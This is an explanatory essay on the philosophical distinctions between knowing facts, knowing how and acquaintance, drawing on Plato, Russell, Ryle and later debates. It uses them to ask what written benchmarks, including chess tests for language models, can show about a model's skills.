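# Can verbal benchmarks detect know-how and acquaintance in AI systems?

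## What kinds of knowing do philosophers and languages distinguish?

Philosophers commonly divide knowledge into three kinds: knowledge of facts, knowledge of how to do things, and acquaintance with people, places and experiences. For example, someone who has never been to Lisbon can know that it lies on the Tagus and that an earthquake wrecked it in 1755. A courier who works there may be able to find the quickest way between any two streets but be unable to name half the streets in the city. A woman whose parents drove her everywhere as a child may be well acquainted with Lisbon, yet get lost whenever she walks home alone.

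Knowing about the Tagus and the earthquake is *knowledge-that*, or propositional knowledge, which is knowledge of something a sentence can state. The courier has *know-how*, knowledge of how to do something. Philosophers dispute whether know-how is itself a kind of knowledge-that. The woman has *acquaintance*, knowledge of a thing, person, place or experience through direct contact rather than descriptions. Introductory courses teach the same division, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*. Its examples are friends and pets for acquaintance, the location of Ithaca for knowledge-that, and playing the piano or making a pie for know-how.

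The division matters for judging artificial intelligence because developers usually test it with verbal benchmarks. A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how text continues, and that developers then usually train further to answer questions and follow instructions. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. A verbal benchmark asks its questions in words and grades the answers. It tests knowledge-that most directly, since facts can be stated in sentences. It is harder to say how much it can show about the courier's knowledge or the woman's, partly because the borders between the three kinds are less firm than the textbook list suggests.

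### The evidence from grammar

Textbooks usually introduce the three kinds through three constructions: "know that" with a clause, "know how to" with a verb, and "know" with a noun. This pattern holds for the standard examples but not far beyond them. Burnyeat's *Episteme*, an essay on the Greek vocabulary of knowledge, gives some English sentences that break it. "He knows how to find her" normally means that he knows where she is, which is a fact. "He knows the answer" has the same form as "He knows John Smith", but what he knows is a fact. If someone points at a cyclist and says "I know that *that* is how to ride a bicycle", it is unclear whether the speaker is claiming to know a fact or to have a skill. One could add "She knows French", where a noun follows the verb but the knowledge is mostly skill.

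Other languages seem to distinguish kinds of knowing better than English does, because they have more verbs for it. The English philosopher John Grote emphasized this in 1865, when he distinguished "knowledge of acquaintance" from "knowledge-about". He found the same distinction in Greek (*gnonai* and *eidenai*), Latin (*noscere* and *scire*), German (*kennen* and *wissen*) and French (*connaître* and *savoir*). Three years later the physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz made a similar distinction in German. He used *Wissen* for knowledge that speech can communicate, and *Kennen* for familiarity with phenomena, which could not be put into words however precise and certain it was.

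Verbs for knowing don't always mark these distinctions. French speakers use *connaître* for knowing a city and *savoir* for knowing a fact about it. But they also say *savoir nager*, "to know how to swim", so the French pair doesn't separate know-how from knowledge-that, even if it marks acquaintance. German speakers ordinarily use neither verb in Grote's pair for swimming; they say *schwimmen können*, with the verb for "can". The Russian verb *umet'*, which dictionaries translate as "know how to", seems to fit know-how exactly, since Russians apply it even to a swimmer who can't swim at the moment because of a broken leg. But Burnyeat points out that its perfective form can describe a man who once contrived to escape from prison, without implying that he could do it again.

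The acquaintance verbs in these pairs also cover other kinds of knowledge. The French name for the theory of knowledge is *théorie de la connaissance*, from *connaître*, and one modern French translation of Aristotle uses *connaître* for knowing a cause and *savoir* for knowing that it is the cause, in the same sentence. Burnyeat concludes that the two verbs differ more in the constructions they take than in what they mean. That seems right, and the inference from verbs to kinds of knowledge is shaky in any case, since English uses one verb for all three kinds and nobody concludes that English speakers have only one kind of knowledge.

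### Plato's vocabulary

Ancient Greek seems the most likely language to have a separate word for each kind of knowledge. It has three prominent nouns for knowledge, *episteme* (usually "knowledge"), *techne* ("craft" or "art") and *gnosis*, and three verbs, *epistasthai*, *eidenai* and *gignoskein*. In the 1950s and 1960s, several scholars asked whether Plato had seen the difference between acquaintance and knowledge-that, and some took *gignoskein* and *gnosis* as his words for acquaintance.

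The linguist John Lyons had meanwhile collected and classified every occurrence of these words in Plato, in *Structural Semantics* (1963). These are some of his counts for the verbs, as Burnyeat reports them:

| Verb | With a that-clause or an indirect question | With a person as its object |
|---|---|---|
| *eidenai* | 277 | 7 |
| *gignoskein* | 66 | 27 |
| *epistasthai* | 7 | 1 |

*Gignoskein* takes a clause more than twice as often as it takes a person, whereas a verb meaning acquaintance should appear mainly with persons and things and seldom with clauses. Even when a noun follows it, the knowledge is often factual. When Plato writes that not every woman, child or beast "knows the healthy for itself", he means that they do not know *what* is healthy for them. Burnyeat gives a better example from Heraclitus, who wrote before Plato and complained that the poet Hesiod did not know (*gignoskein*)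 day and night, "for they are one". Hesiod had experienced both, but according to Heraclitus he did not know that they form a unity.

Lyons found a system in which no word belongs exclusively to one kind of knowledge. *Eidenai* is the general verb and can replace either of the two specialised verbs, depending on the context. *Episteme* is the general noun and can replace *techne* or *gnosis*, but its related verb, *epistasthai*, is one of the specialised ones. Know-how is the easiest kind of knowledge to identify in this vocabulary. *Epistasthai* with an infinitive is often well translated as "know how to", and Burnyeat grants that the contrast between know-how and knowledge-that is the only part of the modern scheme that a reader can partially locate in Plato's words.

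Lyons later went back on this in two articles, published in 1979 and 1981. He tentatively suggested that each verb had a typical meaning after all: knowledge-that for *eidenai*, know-how for *epistasthai*, and acquaintance for *gignoskein*. Burnyeat objects that Lyons changed his measure halfway. Lyons assigned *gignoskein* to acquaintance because it takes persons more often than the other verbs do, but he assigned *eidenai* to facts because it takes clauses more often than it takes anything else. The second measure would make *gignoskein* a verb for facts too. The objection looks decisive as far as the counts go, but Lyons's proposal was partly about which meaning a native speaker would think of first, and no count of Plato's sentences could settle that.

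The Greek word *techne* only partly matches the modern idea of know-how. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Episteme and Techne*, Xenophon, who like Plato wrote Socratic dialogues, counts harp-playing, generalship, cooking and carpentry as crafts, and he calls many of the same activities *episteme* (knowledge) without marking any difference. Plato often does the same. He calls the physician's craft "the knowledge of health" in the *Charmides*, and he treats measurement as both a craft and a kind of knowledge in the *Protagoras*. But he also requires more of a craftsman than good results. In the *Gorgias*, *techne* differs from mere experience (*empeiria*) because the person who has it can give an account of the thing treated and of why the treatment works. The *Laws* contrasts a slave doctor, who relies on experience and can give no such account, with a free doctor who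 explains himself to his patients. The slave doctor might well cure people, in which case he would have know-how in the modern sense but not *techne* in Plato's.

In the *Charmides*, Socrates similarly proposes to examine a physician by checking whether what he says is true and what he does is right. Plato treated these as two parts of one examination, since a real craftsman would pass both. A verbal benchmark in medicine that asks only for statements covers only the first part.

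In *Techne and Episteme in Plato's Republic*, Hulme argues that the two nouns are not interchangeable in that dialogue. On her reading, both name rational practices, but *techne* contrasts with experience and *episteme* with opinion. Plato uses only *episteme* when dividing up the mind's faculties, and only *techne* when disparaging people who work for a living. Lyons's scheme, as Burnyeat presents it, can accommodate much of this, because a general noun can replace a specific one in many places but not vice versa. Aristotle did separate the two words sharply, at least in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. There *episteme* concerns what cannot be otherwise, such as the truths of mathematics, and *techne* is a disposition to make things with true reasoning. But this distinction depends on what the knowledge is about, so a carpenter's knowledge *that* oak splits along the grain would not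 count as *episteme*, even though it is knowledge of a fact.

### Acquaintance and description

We can't, then, learn what acquaintance is from vocabulary. The psychologist and philosopher William James adopted Grote's terms and turned to examples. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), he lists the colour blue, the flavour of a pear, a second of time as it passes, and an inch, which he knows "when I move my finger through it". He writes that he can say nothing about the inner nature of these things and cannot "make a blind man guess what blue is like". The most he can do for friends who lack the acquaintance is to tell them to go to certain places and act in certain ways, after which they will probably meet the thing for themselves.

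Bertrand Russell defined acquaintance twenty years later, and in Burnyeat's opinion he is the only philosopher who has done so without relying on grammar. Russell read his account, *Knowledge By Acquaintance And Knowledge By Description*, to the Aristotelian Society in London in March 1911 and expanded it the next year in a short book for general readers. He proposed that a subject is acquainted with an object when the subject is directly aware of the object itself, without inference or judgement. "S is acquainted with O" therefore means the same as "O is presented to S". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance vs. Description* explains that acquaintance is a real relation between two things and compares it to kicking, because one can have beliefs about something that does not exist but cannot kick it or be acquainted with it.

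On this definition, people are most clearly acquainted with sense-data, by which Russell meant colours, noises, textures and the like exactly as they appear. Somebody looking at a table is acquainted with a patch of brown and a certain shape. They can also state truths about the brown, such as that it is rather dark, but Russell thought that doing so would not make them know the colour itself any better than seeing it did. He thought people are also acquainted with what they notice by introspection, such as a desire for food.

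Russell thought we are also acquainted with universals, meaning general qualities and relations. A person who has seen enough yellow things becomes aware of yellow itself. We also know that if one thing is before another, and that other is before a third, then the first is before the third. Russell argued that because this knowledge is not about any particular things, it cannot consist of awareness of particular cases, so we must be acquainted with the relation "before" itself.

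Russell wavered on whether we are acquainted with the self. In the paper, he tried defining "I" as the subject of the awarenesses of which I am aware, but saw that the definition was circular because it used "I", and left the matter open. In the book, he thought acquaintance with the self was probable but not certain. By 1914 he denied it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Physical objects and other people's minds are not on Russell's list. Such exclusions usually rest on a test of doubt: if a person could be in exactly the same state while the thing did not exist, as in a vivid dream, then the person is not acquainted with the thing. A vivid enough dream could reproduce every sight and sound of Lisbon, so by this standard nobody is acquainted with the city, not even the woman who grew up there. She is acquainted only with sights and sounds that she connects with it.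 Some later philosophers allow acquaintance with physical objects, and in the ordinary sense of the word, people are acquainted with cities and with each other. This wider sense is the natural one for questions about machines, but Russell's arguments concern a narrower one.

People know everything else by description. A definite description is a phrase of the form "the so-and-so", and to know a thing by description is to know that exactly one thing fits the phrase. In modern logical notation, with F for the property in question, this is ∃x(Fx ∧ ∀y(Fy → y = x)), which means that something is F and nothing else is. Before an election, a voter knows that the candidate with the most votes will win, and she may even have met that person. But she does not yet know which candidate it is, so her knowledge of that person as the winner is what Russell calls merely descriptive.

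Descriptions can be closer to acquaintance or further from it. Russell's example is Bismarck. If there is acquaintance with the self, Bismarck could make judgements about himself directly. His friends had sense-data that they connected with his body. Later generations have the description "the first Chancellor of the German Empire" and testimony that they heard or read. The man with the iron mask is further from acquaintance, since people know some facts about him but not who he was. The longest-lived of men is further still, since nobody knows anything about him beyond what the phrase implies.

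All of this rests on a principle that Russell called fundamental: a person can understand a proposition only if they are acquainted with every constituent of it. His reason was that we cannot judge or suppose something without knowing what our judgement or supposition is about. On his theory, someone who judges that A loves B stands in a relation to A, to loving and to B, and must be acquainted with each. People today are not acquainted with Julius Caesar, so when they make judgements about him, they must really be using some description, perhaps "the man whose name was *Julius Caesar*". Every element of that description must finally lead back to something they have met, if only the sound or look of the name. Knowledge by description thus extends beyond people's own experience, but it still depends on what they have experienced. If Russell is right, a reader who had never been acquainted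 with anything would understand nothing in a biography of Bismarck, however long it was.

Russell offered fairly thin support for this strong claim. He thought the principle evident to anyone who understood it. He considered but rejected the obvious alternative, that people judge by means of ideas which stand for things, because ideas would then form a veil between the mind and the world. A philosopher who accepts mental representations will not find that objection very persuasive. Russell also insisted that knowing a thing by acquaintance is logically independent of knowing any truth about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of what calling this "knowledge" adds to simply being acquainted, and an answer is hard to find in Russell's writings.

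### Two questions, not one

The list of three kinds of knowing is more recent than it seems, and it joins two unrelated contrasts. Burnyeat traces both to the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who took the contrast between acquaintance and knowledge-that from Russell and, in the 1940s, contrasted know-how with knowledge-that to attack Descartes's picture of the mind. Textbooks have put the two contrasts together since A. J. Ayer's *The Problem of Knowledge* (1956). Knowledge-that appears in both, but neither compares know-how with acquaintance.

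There is still a case for grouping these kinds of knowing together. Edward Craig argued in a 1990 book that skills and acquaintance deserve to be called knowledge because people who have them can be sources of information for others. The courier and the woman are both good people to ask about Lisbon. Verbal benchmarks use a model in much the same way, as a source of information, and score the information it gives.

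Know-how and acquaintance require different evidence. To find out whether a courier knows how to get across town, one can send him a few times. If he keeps arriving quickly, it makes little difference whether he learned from maps or by trial and error. Acquaintance depends on the knower's past contact with the thing known. Two people might give identical accounts of a castle hill at dusk, one from memory and the other from novels, and only the first would be acquainted with it. So a written test might measure skill very well and still not measure acquaintance. Likewise, proving that a model lacks acquaintance would not show that it lacks know-how in a field such as programming, where writing a working program is an exercise of the skill.

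The philosophical disputes about know-how and acquaintance are likewise separate. If know-how turned out to be a kind of knowledge-that, one objection to testing it with sentences would no longer apply. That would change nothing for acquaintance, which, according to both James and Russell, further sentences do not supply.

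## Is knowing how to do something a kind of knowing facts?

Ryle (1946) argued in *Knowing How and Knowing That* that knowing how to do something is not a kind of knowing facts. He was opposing a doctrine he thought prevailed among philosophers, that people cook, joke or command an army intelligently only because they are also considering propositions about how to do it. Ryle called its defenders intellectualists. Philosophers now use *intellectualism* for the view that know-how is a kind of knowledge-that, whether or not the person considers any propositions, and *anti-intellectualism* for the denial.

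### The regress

Ryle's main argument was that if every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act of thinking, no intelligent act could ever begin. He compared this to borrowing: if nobody had any money, nobody could get a loan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs one version of the argument from three premises:

1. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition.
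2. Anyone who does something employs their knowledge of how to do it.
3. To employ one's knowledge of a proposition, one must contemplate that proposition.

Suppose that doing something requires using know-how, that know-how is knowledge of a proposition, and that using such knowledge requires contemplating the proposition. A cook who makes an omelette must then contemplate a proposition about omelettes. But contemplating is also something she does, so she must use her knowledge of how to contemplate, which requires contemplating a further proposition, and so on. She would have to complete infinitely many acts of thought before she could start cooking. Since people do make omelettes, at least one premise is false, and Ryle's followers reject the premise that know-how is knowledge of a proposition.

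Intellectualists keep that claim and reject the others. Carl Ginet in 1975, and Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson in 2001, replied that people do many things without employing any know-how. A clumsy man who trips and tumbles isn't using knowledge of how to tumble, whereas a clown who tumbles on purpose is. So the claim that doing something employs know-how is plausible only for intentional actions, and contemplating a proposition need not be intentional. A driver who brakes at a red light uses her knowledge that the light is red, but she doesn't set out to think about it. Ginet also doubted that she needs to contemplate anything. When people leave a room by turning the knob and pushing the door, they show that they know it opens that way, without formulating the thought in their minds or out loud.

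Some philosophers have revived the regress by dropping the reference to intention. Remembering to check the blind spot when reversing a car is intelligent, even though nobody decides to remember. If every intelligent performance draws on know-how, and bringing the right fact to mind at the right moment is an intelligent performance, the regress starts again. Intellectualists answer that the driver's remembering can be evidence of her know-how without any further know-how guiding it, just as a tree's rings are evidence of its age. That may stop the regress, but it doesn't explain why the driver remembered at the right moment, which is the kind of intelligence Ryle wanted to explain. Stanley has a better reply. If using knowledge always took further know-how, so would using know-how, and Ryle would face a regress of his own.

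So the argument refutes the idea that skilled action needs a prior act of thinking, but it leaves open whether a skilled person is in a *state* of knowing certain facts. Some scholars think Ryle never aimed to do more than refute that idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* goes further and argues that his opponents cannot restate the dispute in terms of mental states without begging the question against him.

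### The stupid chess player

Another of Ryle's arguments matters more for testing. Ryle imagines a good chess player telling a bad one every rule, tactical maxim and trick he can think of. The bad player can then recite them all correctly on demand, yet he may still play stupidly. According to Ryle, no list of truths would be enough to make him play well.

An intellectualist might object that the bad player has only learned some sentences by heart, and that he would play well if he seriously considered the right maxim at the right moment. Ryle replied that a stupid player probably wouldn't think of the right maxim when he needed it. If it did occur to him by luck, he might not see that it applied to the position, or how. Teaching him a further truth about when the maxim applies wouldn't solve the problem, because he would have to apply that truth too.

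Ryle made the same point with a puzzle of Lewis Carroll's. A pupil understands an argument's premises and conclusion but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher adds the proposition that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts and recites it, but still doesn't see the connection. More propositions of this sort won't help him. He lacks the ability to move from some facts to others, and for Ryle, knowing a rule of inference is that ability.

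Stanley has suggested that this pupil doesn't understand the premises, because part of understanding the word "if" is being disposed to draw such conclusions. The suggestion relies on a controversial theory of meaning. Accepting it would also mean accepting much of Ryle's view, since a pupil could then repeat a sentence, sincerely agree to it and still not understand it.

Ryle also argued that people can know how to do something without knowing the relevant truths. His examples were a clever cook who has never considered any general truths about cooking, and a pupil who argues well but has never heard of formal logic. He knew that intellectualists would credit such people with "implicit" knowledge of the truths, and he called this a "shuffle". He wrote that even implicit knowledge would not explain their success, because a fool might have the same knowledge and still perform badly.

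### Knowing of a way to swim

Anti-intellectualism was the usual view among philosophers for half a century, until Stanley and Williamson challenged it with an argument from grammar. If Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper, she knows the answer to a question, and the answer is a proposition, perhaps that the station kiosk sells them. The same goes for knowing what to do in an emergency or who can play the piano. "Mary knows how to swim" has the same form, so it should have the same kind of meaning. For a person S and an activity F, their proposal is:

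S knows how to F if and only if there is some way *w* such that S knows that *w* is a way for S to F.

On Stanley and Williamson's account, knowing one way to do something is enough to know how to do it, so someone with a single recipe for pasta knows how to make pasta. Barker (2024) explains in *Knowing How and Being Able* that "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" could be about how she *ought* to ride or how she *could*, and about Hannah herself or people in general. Stanley and Williamson settle the ambiguity by focusing on how Hannah herself could ride.

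Grammar is weak evidence here, for the same reason that Greek and French verbs were weak evidence for kinds of knowledge. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, concluded that Stanley and Williamson had given no reason to take their proposal seriously. The proposal also faces a more direct objection. Suppose a woman who can't swim is standing beside a pool with her instructor, who points at a swimmer and says, "That is a way in which you could swim too." This is true, and the woman believes it on good authority. She therefore knows, of some way *w*, that *w* is a way for her to swim, but she still can't swim.

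Stanley and Williamson had anticipated this with an example. John sees himself in a mirror with his trousers on fire, but he takes the mirror for a window and the man for someone else. He believes that *that man's* trousers are on fire but not yet that *his own* are, although on Stanley and Williamson's theory the two beliefs have the same content. The beliefs differ in how John thinks of the man, which philosophers call a mode of presentation. Stanley and Williamson would say that the woman at the pool thinks of the way of swimming as "that way", whereas the swimmer thinks of the same way under a *practical mode of presentation*, which know-how requires.

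Many critics found this obscure. If grasping a way of swimming practically can only be explained as grasping it the way people who know how to swim do, the definition is circular. Stanley later tried to do without the notion. He pointed out that the woman could swim only after training, and proposed that know-how requires knowledge of a way one could swim in one's *present* physical state. Ephraim Glick replied with the case of a skilled swimmer who loses her memory of how she swims, though her body hasn't changed. She watches a recording of herself from the day before and learns that she can, in her present state, swim like that, but she would still drown. The case suggests that facts about one's own body are no substitute for practical grasp, although one might doubt that a person who would drown is able to swim at all.

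### Pavese's programs

The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has given the fullest account of what practical grasp might be. She began from the logician Gottlob Frege's distinction between a thing and the ways of picking it out, which he called senses. "The morning star" and "the evening star" have different senses but pick out the same planet, Venus. Pavese (2015), in *Practical Senses*, argues that computer programs provide examples of practical senses. Computer scientists can define a program's meaning by the steps a machine takes to run it. One program might multiply 6 by 4 by adding 6 four times, while another looks the product up in a table. Both produce the same number in different ways, just as the two names pick out Venus in different ways. Pavese (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, offers such programs as an answer to people who doubt that practical senses exist.

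In this model, a system has a stock of elementary operations at any given time, which it can perform without breaking them down further. A program for a task divides the task into parts until every part is one of these operations, and combines the parts in ways that the system can also execute. A system that represents a task through such a program can therefore perform the task. This removes the circularity, because the system needs no further instructions to perform an elementary operation.

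In *Practical Representation*, Pavese uses an electronic keyboard to show how one task can have several practical representations. On an ordinary keyboard, a player needs four key presses for a four-note tune. Another keyboard has a red button that plays all four notes in order with one press. The two keyboards produce the same tune from different commands. Pavese compares practice to acquiring such buttons, since experiments suggest that with repetition people come to execute a sequence of movements as a single unit, a process called chunking. An experienced cook can treat "make a white sauce" as one instruction, but a beginner needs it broken down into melting, stirring and pouring.

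On this model, the woman at the pool has a visual representation of the stroke, but it isn't made up of movements her body can perform on command. Her instructor's sentence is true, but it doesn't give her any of those movements.

Pavese grants that the analogy has limits. One can explain how a keyboard works without calling its keys representations, so she has to argue separately that the commands in the human motor system are representations. Other philosophers object that these commands aren't concepts, so they don't fit into a theory about knowing propositions. Pavese replies that practical representations can be nonconceptual. A follower of Ryle may then question how far the account is still intellectualist, since it explains know-how mostly through elementary operations, which are abilities. An intellectualist can answer that the swimmer still knows a truth, namely that this is a way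 for her to swim. The two camps then seem to disagree mainly about which part of what the swimmer has should be called know-how.

Intellectualists treat know-how as a fairly sophisticated achievement, which makes animals a harder case for them. In *Dumb like a fox?*, Robertson and Springle (2026) examine three intellectualist attempts to explain animals' apparent know-how and find all three inadequate.

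### Know-how without ability

On Pavese's model, anyone who grasps a task practically is able to perform it, but many intellectualists have denied that know-how requires ability. In *Know-how and concept possession*, Bengson and Moffett (2007) discuss the Olympic figure skater Irina Slutskaya and the quintuple salchow, a jump with five turns in the air that, as far as they knew, no skater had landed. They are equally confident that she knows how to do the jump and that she can't do it, and they see no contradiction. They also point out that a skater can deliberately practise a jump she has never landed, and they ask what she would be practising if she didn't know how to do it.

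Bengson and Moffett contrast this with addition. "Irina knows how to add, but she is unable to do so" does sound contradictory. They explain the difference by what it takes to understand each activity. Someone who can't do simple sums doesn't understand addition. If she tries several times to add one and one and writes 1, then 0, then 11, she doesn't understand it, however well she talks about it. But someone can understand a salchow without being able to land one. The division isn't simply between mental and physical activities, because a person may know a procedure for finding any digit of π and be unable to carry it out for a very distant one.

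Stanley and Williamson used the example of a ski instructor who can't perform the stunts she teaches. Barker reports that Bengson, Moffett and Jennifer Wright gave 190 people a fuller version of the story. In it, Pat has taught ski stunts for twenty years and some of his students have won medals, but he has never been able to do the stunts himself. 81% of the people judged both that Pat knows how to do the stunts and that he is unable to do them.

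Barker doesn't dispute that people talk this way, but she objects that Stanley and Williamson's theory is about knowing how one could do something *oneself*, whereas Pat knows how *people* could do the stunts. If there is a way for Pat to do them and he knows it, it is hard to see why he lacks the ability. Broken skis, for instance, would only prevent him from using that ability. If severe arthritis rules out every way for him to do them, there is no such way for him to know. She concludes that both camps should accept that know-how entails ability. This seems right about Pat but is less convincing about the skater, who knows how to set about the jump herself and may not be strong enough to finish it.

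Both camps agree that ability is not sufficient for know-how. In an example by Katherine Hawley, Susie smokes to annoy Joe. He doesn't mind smoke, but he can't stand the way she unconsciously taps her cigarette packet. She annoys him every time she tries, but she doesn't know how to annoy him. *One More Twist* discusses a novice skater, also named Irina, who is wrong about what a salchow is. A neurological abnormality changes both her movements and her sense of them, so she lands a salchow whenever she attempts one. Most people surveyed said she is able to do the jump but doesn't know how.

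These judgements partly depend on language. In one experiment, about 100 English speakers and 100 Japanese speakers read about Tom, a student who has never skied. Before a skiing holiday, he studies a beginner's book from cover to cover and watches videos repeatedly. 19% of the English speakers said that Tom knows how to ski, compared with 68% of the Japanese speakers. An earlier survey tested the opposite case, a boy who sings badly until a surgeon operates on him in his sleep and makes him a good singer without his knowledge. About 70% of English speakers credited him with know-how, compared with 22% or 14% of Japanese speakers, depending on which of two Japanese verbs for knowing the question used.

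Some Japanese philosophers suspect that the Japanese phrase is about how one *ought* to do a thing, which someone can learn from a book but not from an operation. If so, the surveys reveal a difference between phrases rather than between theories of skill. English speakers aren't entirely consistent about ability either, since most credited Pat with know-how and few credited Tom, though neither can perform. Pat's students may have impressed them. Russian speakers can mark the distinction with two verbs, saying that John knows (*znaet*) how to play the piano but can't (*ne umeet*) play it. So when someone claims that a language model "knows how" to do something, one needs to ask whether they mean that it knows how people do it or that it could do it itself.

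### Facts as a kind of know-how

Some philosophers reverse the reduction and treat knowledge-that as a form of know-how. Ryle defended part of this view, arguing that discovering a fact takes skill in investigation and that possessing it takes skill in using it. Suppose a man has memorised a list of road distances and can recite how far Oxford is from Henley. Someone tells him how far Nettlebed, a village on that road, is from Henley, but he can't work out how far Nettlebed is from Oxford. According to Ryle, we would say that he no longer knows the distance from Oxford to Henley, or has put it away where he can't get at it. Ryle compares the way he has this fact to the way a museum has its exhibits, and thinks he needs to be able to use it as a workshop uses its tools.

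Defenders of the full reversal, sometimes called practicalism, hold that knowing a fact is knowing how to represent it and how to use the representation to guide what one does. Ryle's example doesn't prove this, because knowing a fact could require a skill without being one. But if either Ryle or the practicalists are right, reciting a correct answer is incomplete evidence even of knowing the fact, and a tester would need to ask questions that make a person use it.

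### What a correct answer establishes

The bad chess player could get full marks on a test of rules and maxims alone, but neither camp would conclude that he knows how to play well. Anti-intellectualists would say that he lacks the ability. Intellectualists would say that he doesn't grasp the maxims practically, which his answers can't show, because a good player might write the same ones. Likewise, the woman at the pool and an experienced swimmer could both point at the same stroke and truthfully say, "That is a way for me to swim." So even if intellectualism is true, we can't safely infer know-how from correct statements about a method.

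Poor answers are also weak evidence that someone lacks a skill. Ryle noted that someone giving advice has to extract a general principle, express it and get it across, and that the activity itself may not require these abilities. A good cook who lacks them might fail a written exam on cookery.

Some skills, however, are exercised in words. Someone who argues validly in an essay is exercising the skill of arguing, and someone who writes down the right answers to unfamiliar sums is adding. In these cases the text is the performance, so the objection to descriptions doesn't apply. Pavese's model helps distinguish the cases because it makes practical grasp relative to the operations of a particular system. A language model that writes excellent swimming instructions has broken the stroke into movements a human body can make. Those instructions may be a practical representation for a trained swimmer,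 but the language model has no arms or legs to execute them. By contrast, a program it writes and runs is made of operations it can carry out with the computer it is using.

But a single good performance is also weak evidence of skill. Ryle thought of a skill as a disposition, a standing tendency to act well in a certain kind of situation, that shows itself in many ways. Someone who knows a rule of inference uses it to draw valid conclusions, and also avoids, spots and corrects fallacies. Ryle contrasted this with drill. A trainer can condition a circus seal to perform complicated tricks perfectly, whereas a recruit who learns to shoot or read a map also learns to recognise and correct his own mistakes.

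In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle asks how we can tell whether a soldier who hits the bull's-eye was skilful or lucky. We can't tell from that shot alone. A skilful soldier can hit the bull's-eye again, or come close, when the wind gets stronger or the target moves, and after a bad shot his next ones will probably land nearer the centre.

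## What does a written test of a skill measure?

Benchmark designers ask many questions to reduce the chance that a model scores well by luck. A model that gets 900 out of 1,000 varied questions right is almost certainly not guessing. It is harder to tell what the model is good at. To judge that, we need to know which questions the designers chose, what form they required the answers to take, how they graded and averaged the answers, and what they concluded from the total.

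### How a benchmark is built

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon, the ability the designers want to measure. One of its examples is GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the task is to give short answers to word problems. The metric is exact match, so an answer earns a point only if it matches the stored one exactly.

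*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) is a more varied test. Its 3,500 questions are based on positions and puzzles from Lichess, a free chess website, and expert comments from a database of annotated games. Of these, 1,100 are about the rules, 600 are about standard patterns such as pins and forks, and 900 are short tactical puzzles. In the rest, the model has to judge which side has the advantage and by how much, or pick the comment that best fits a position.

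Wen and colleagues wrote each position as a line of standard notation. For moves, they required a notation that names the starting square and the destination, so a pawn's advance from e2 to e4 is always e2e4. A program can then grade the answer by comparing it with the stored one, but a model can find the best move and still get no credit because it wrote the move in another notation. The format also affects how hard a question is. Wen and colleagues can make the multiple-choice questions harder without changing the position, by searching the database for wrong comments that resemble the right one.

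Questions about procedures are especially easy to write badly. Elshabrawy, Dass and Goel (2026), in *Constructing Evaluation Datasets for Procedural Reasoning*, had a language model write 690 questions from the materials of a university course on AI. Some of the more natural-sounding questions referred to "the example" or "the process we discussed", so only someone who had been in the lesson could understand them.

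The designers then average the results. If *sᵢ* is 1 for a right answer to question *i* and 0 for a wrong one, the score on *N* questions is (1/*N*) Σ *sᵢ*. Models with different abilities can get the same score. On the chess test, a model that got every question about rules and patterns right and everything else wrong would score 1,700 out of 3,500, or 49%. A model that got about half of each category right would have the same score, but only the second model could solve any puzzles.

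Finally, the designers infer a capability from the score. They may write that a model "can reason mathematically", though they have seen only its answers to some questions. The inference is safe only if those questions are a fair sample of the tasks the capability covers. Bean and colleagues mention the AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

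### Stating a rule, choosing a move, playing a game

Tests of skill contain three kinds of item, and chess has examples of each. A *description item* requires a statement about the skill, such as an explanation of how a knight moves. A *text-performance item* requires the model to use the skill itself in text, for example by writing down a move for a position the tester gives it. In an *environment task*, the system acts over many steps and the tester grades the result, for example by having the model play a whole game and checking whether it wins. Ryle's bad player would do well only on the description item.

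These kinds overlap somewhat. Many of the rule questions in the chess test require a model to identify one piece's legal moves in a given position, so it has to apply the rule rather than state it.

Choosing a move is also only part of playing, so a good puzzle score is weak evidence that a system can play. Wen and colleagues used puzzles that have a single best move and a solution shorter than six half-moves, and they graded only the first move. In a real game, nobody tells the player that there is a winning move to find, and she has to play from the position her earlier moves created. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) introduces KinGPT, a very small model that can do nothing except solve chess puzzles. On a large sample of beginners' puzzles, KinGPT beat recent language models that their developers had trained on chess.

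Whole games give better evidence. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), which tested more than 50 language models, only the strongest consistently beat an opponent that moved at random, even when the models could ask for a list of legal moves. OpenAI's o3, at a low effort setting, was rated 758 on the Elo scale, which chess organisations use to compare players by their results. Models have since become much better. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) rates OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol at 2071 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201, on a scale where the median grandmaster has 2730. The ratings in the two papers come from different tests, so one can't simply subtract them, but a player rated above 2000 can certainly play chess.

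A poor result in an environment task is harder to interpret. In *LLM CHESS*, a model has to choose actions in a conversation as well as moves on the board, so it may lose because it handles the conversation badly. Similarly, an AI agent may fail a task in an evaluation because it is unfamiliar with a tool.

### When the text is the performance

Writing a chess move down loses nothing that matters, because the way a player physically moves the pieces doesn't affect who wins. The same is true of several other skills. A mathematician writes a proof, and a reader or a proof-checking program can check its steps. A translator produces a text, which someone who knows both languages can compare with the original. A programmer writes code, which a tester can run. A verbal test can exercise these skills directly, as it can with arguing in an essay.

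A written test measures a skill only if its designers choose the right format. A multiple-choice question about proofs tests whether a model can recognise a valid proof, which may be much easier than writing one. According to Bean and colleagues, 18.5% of the benchmarks they reviewed used only multiple choice. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query that correctly answers a question.

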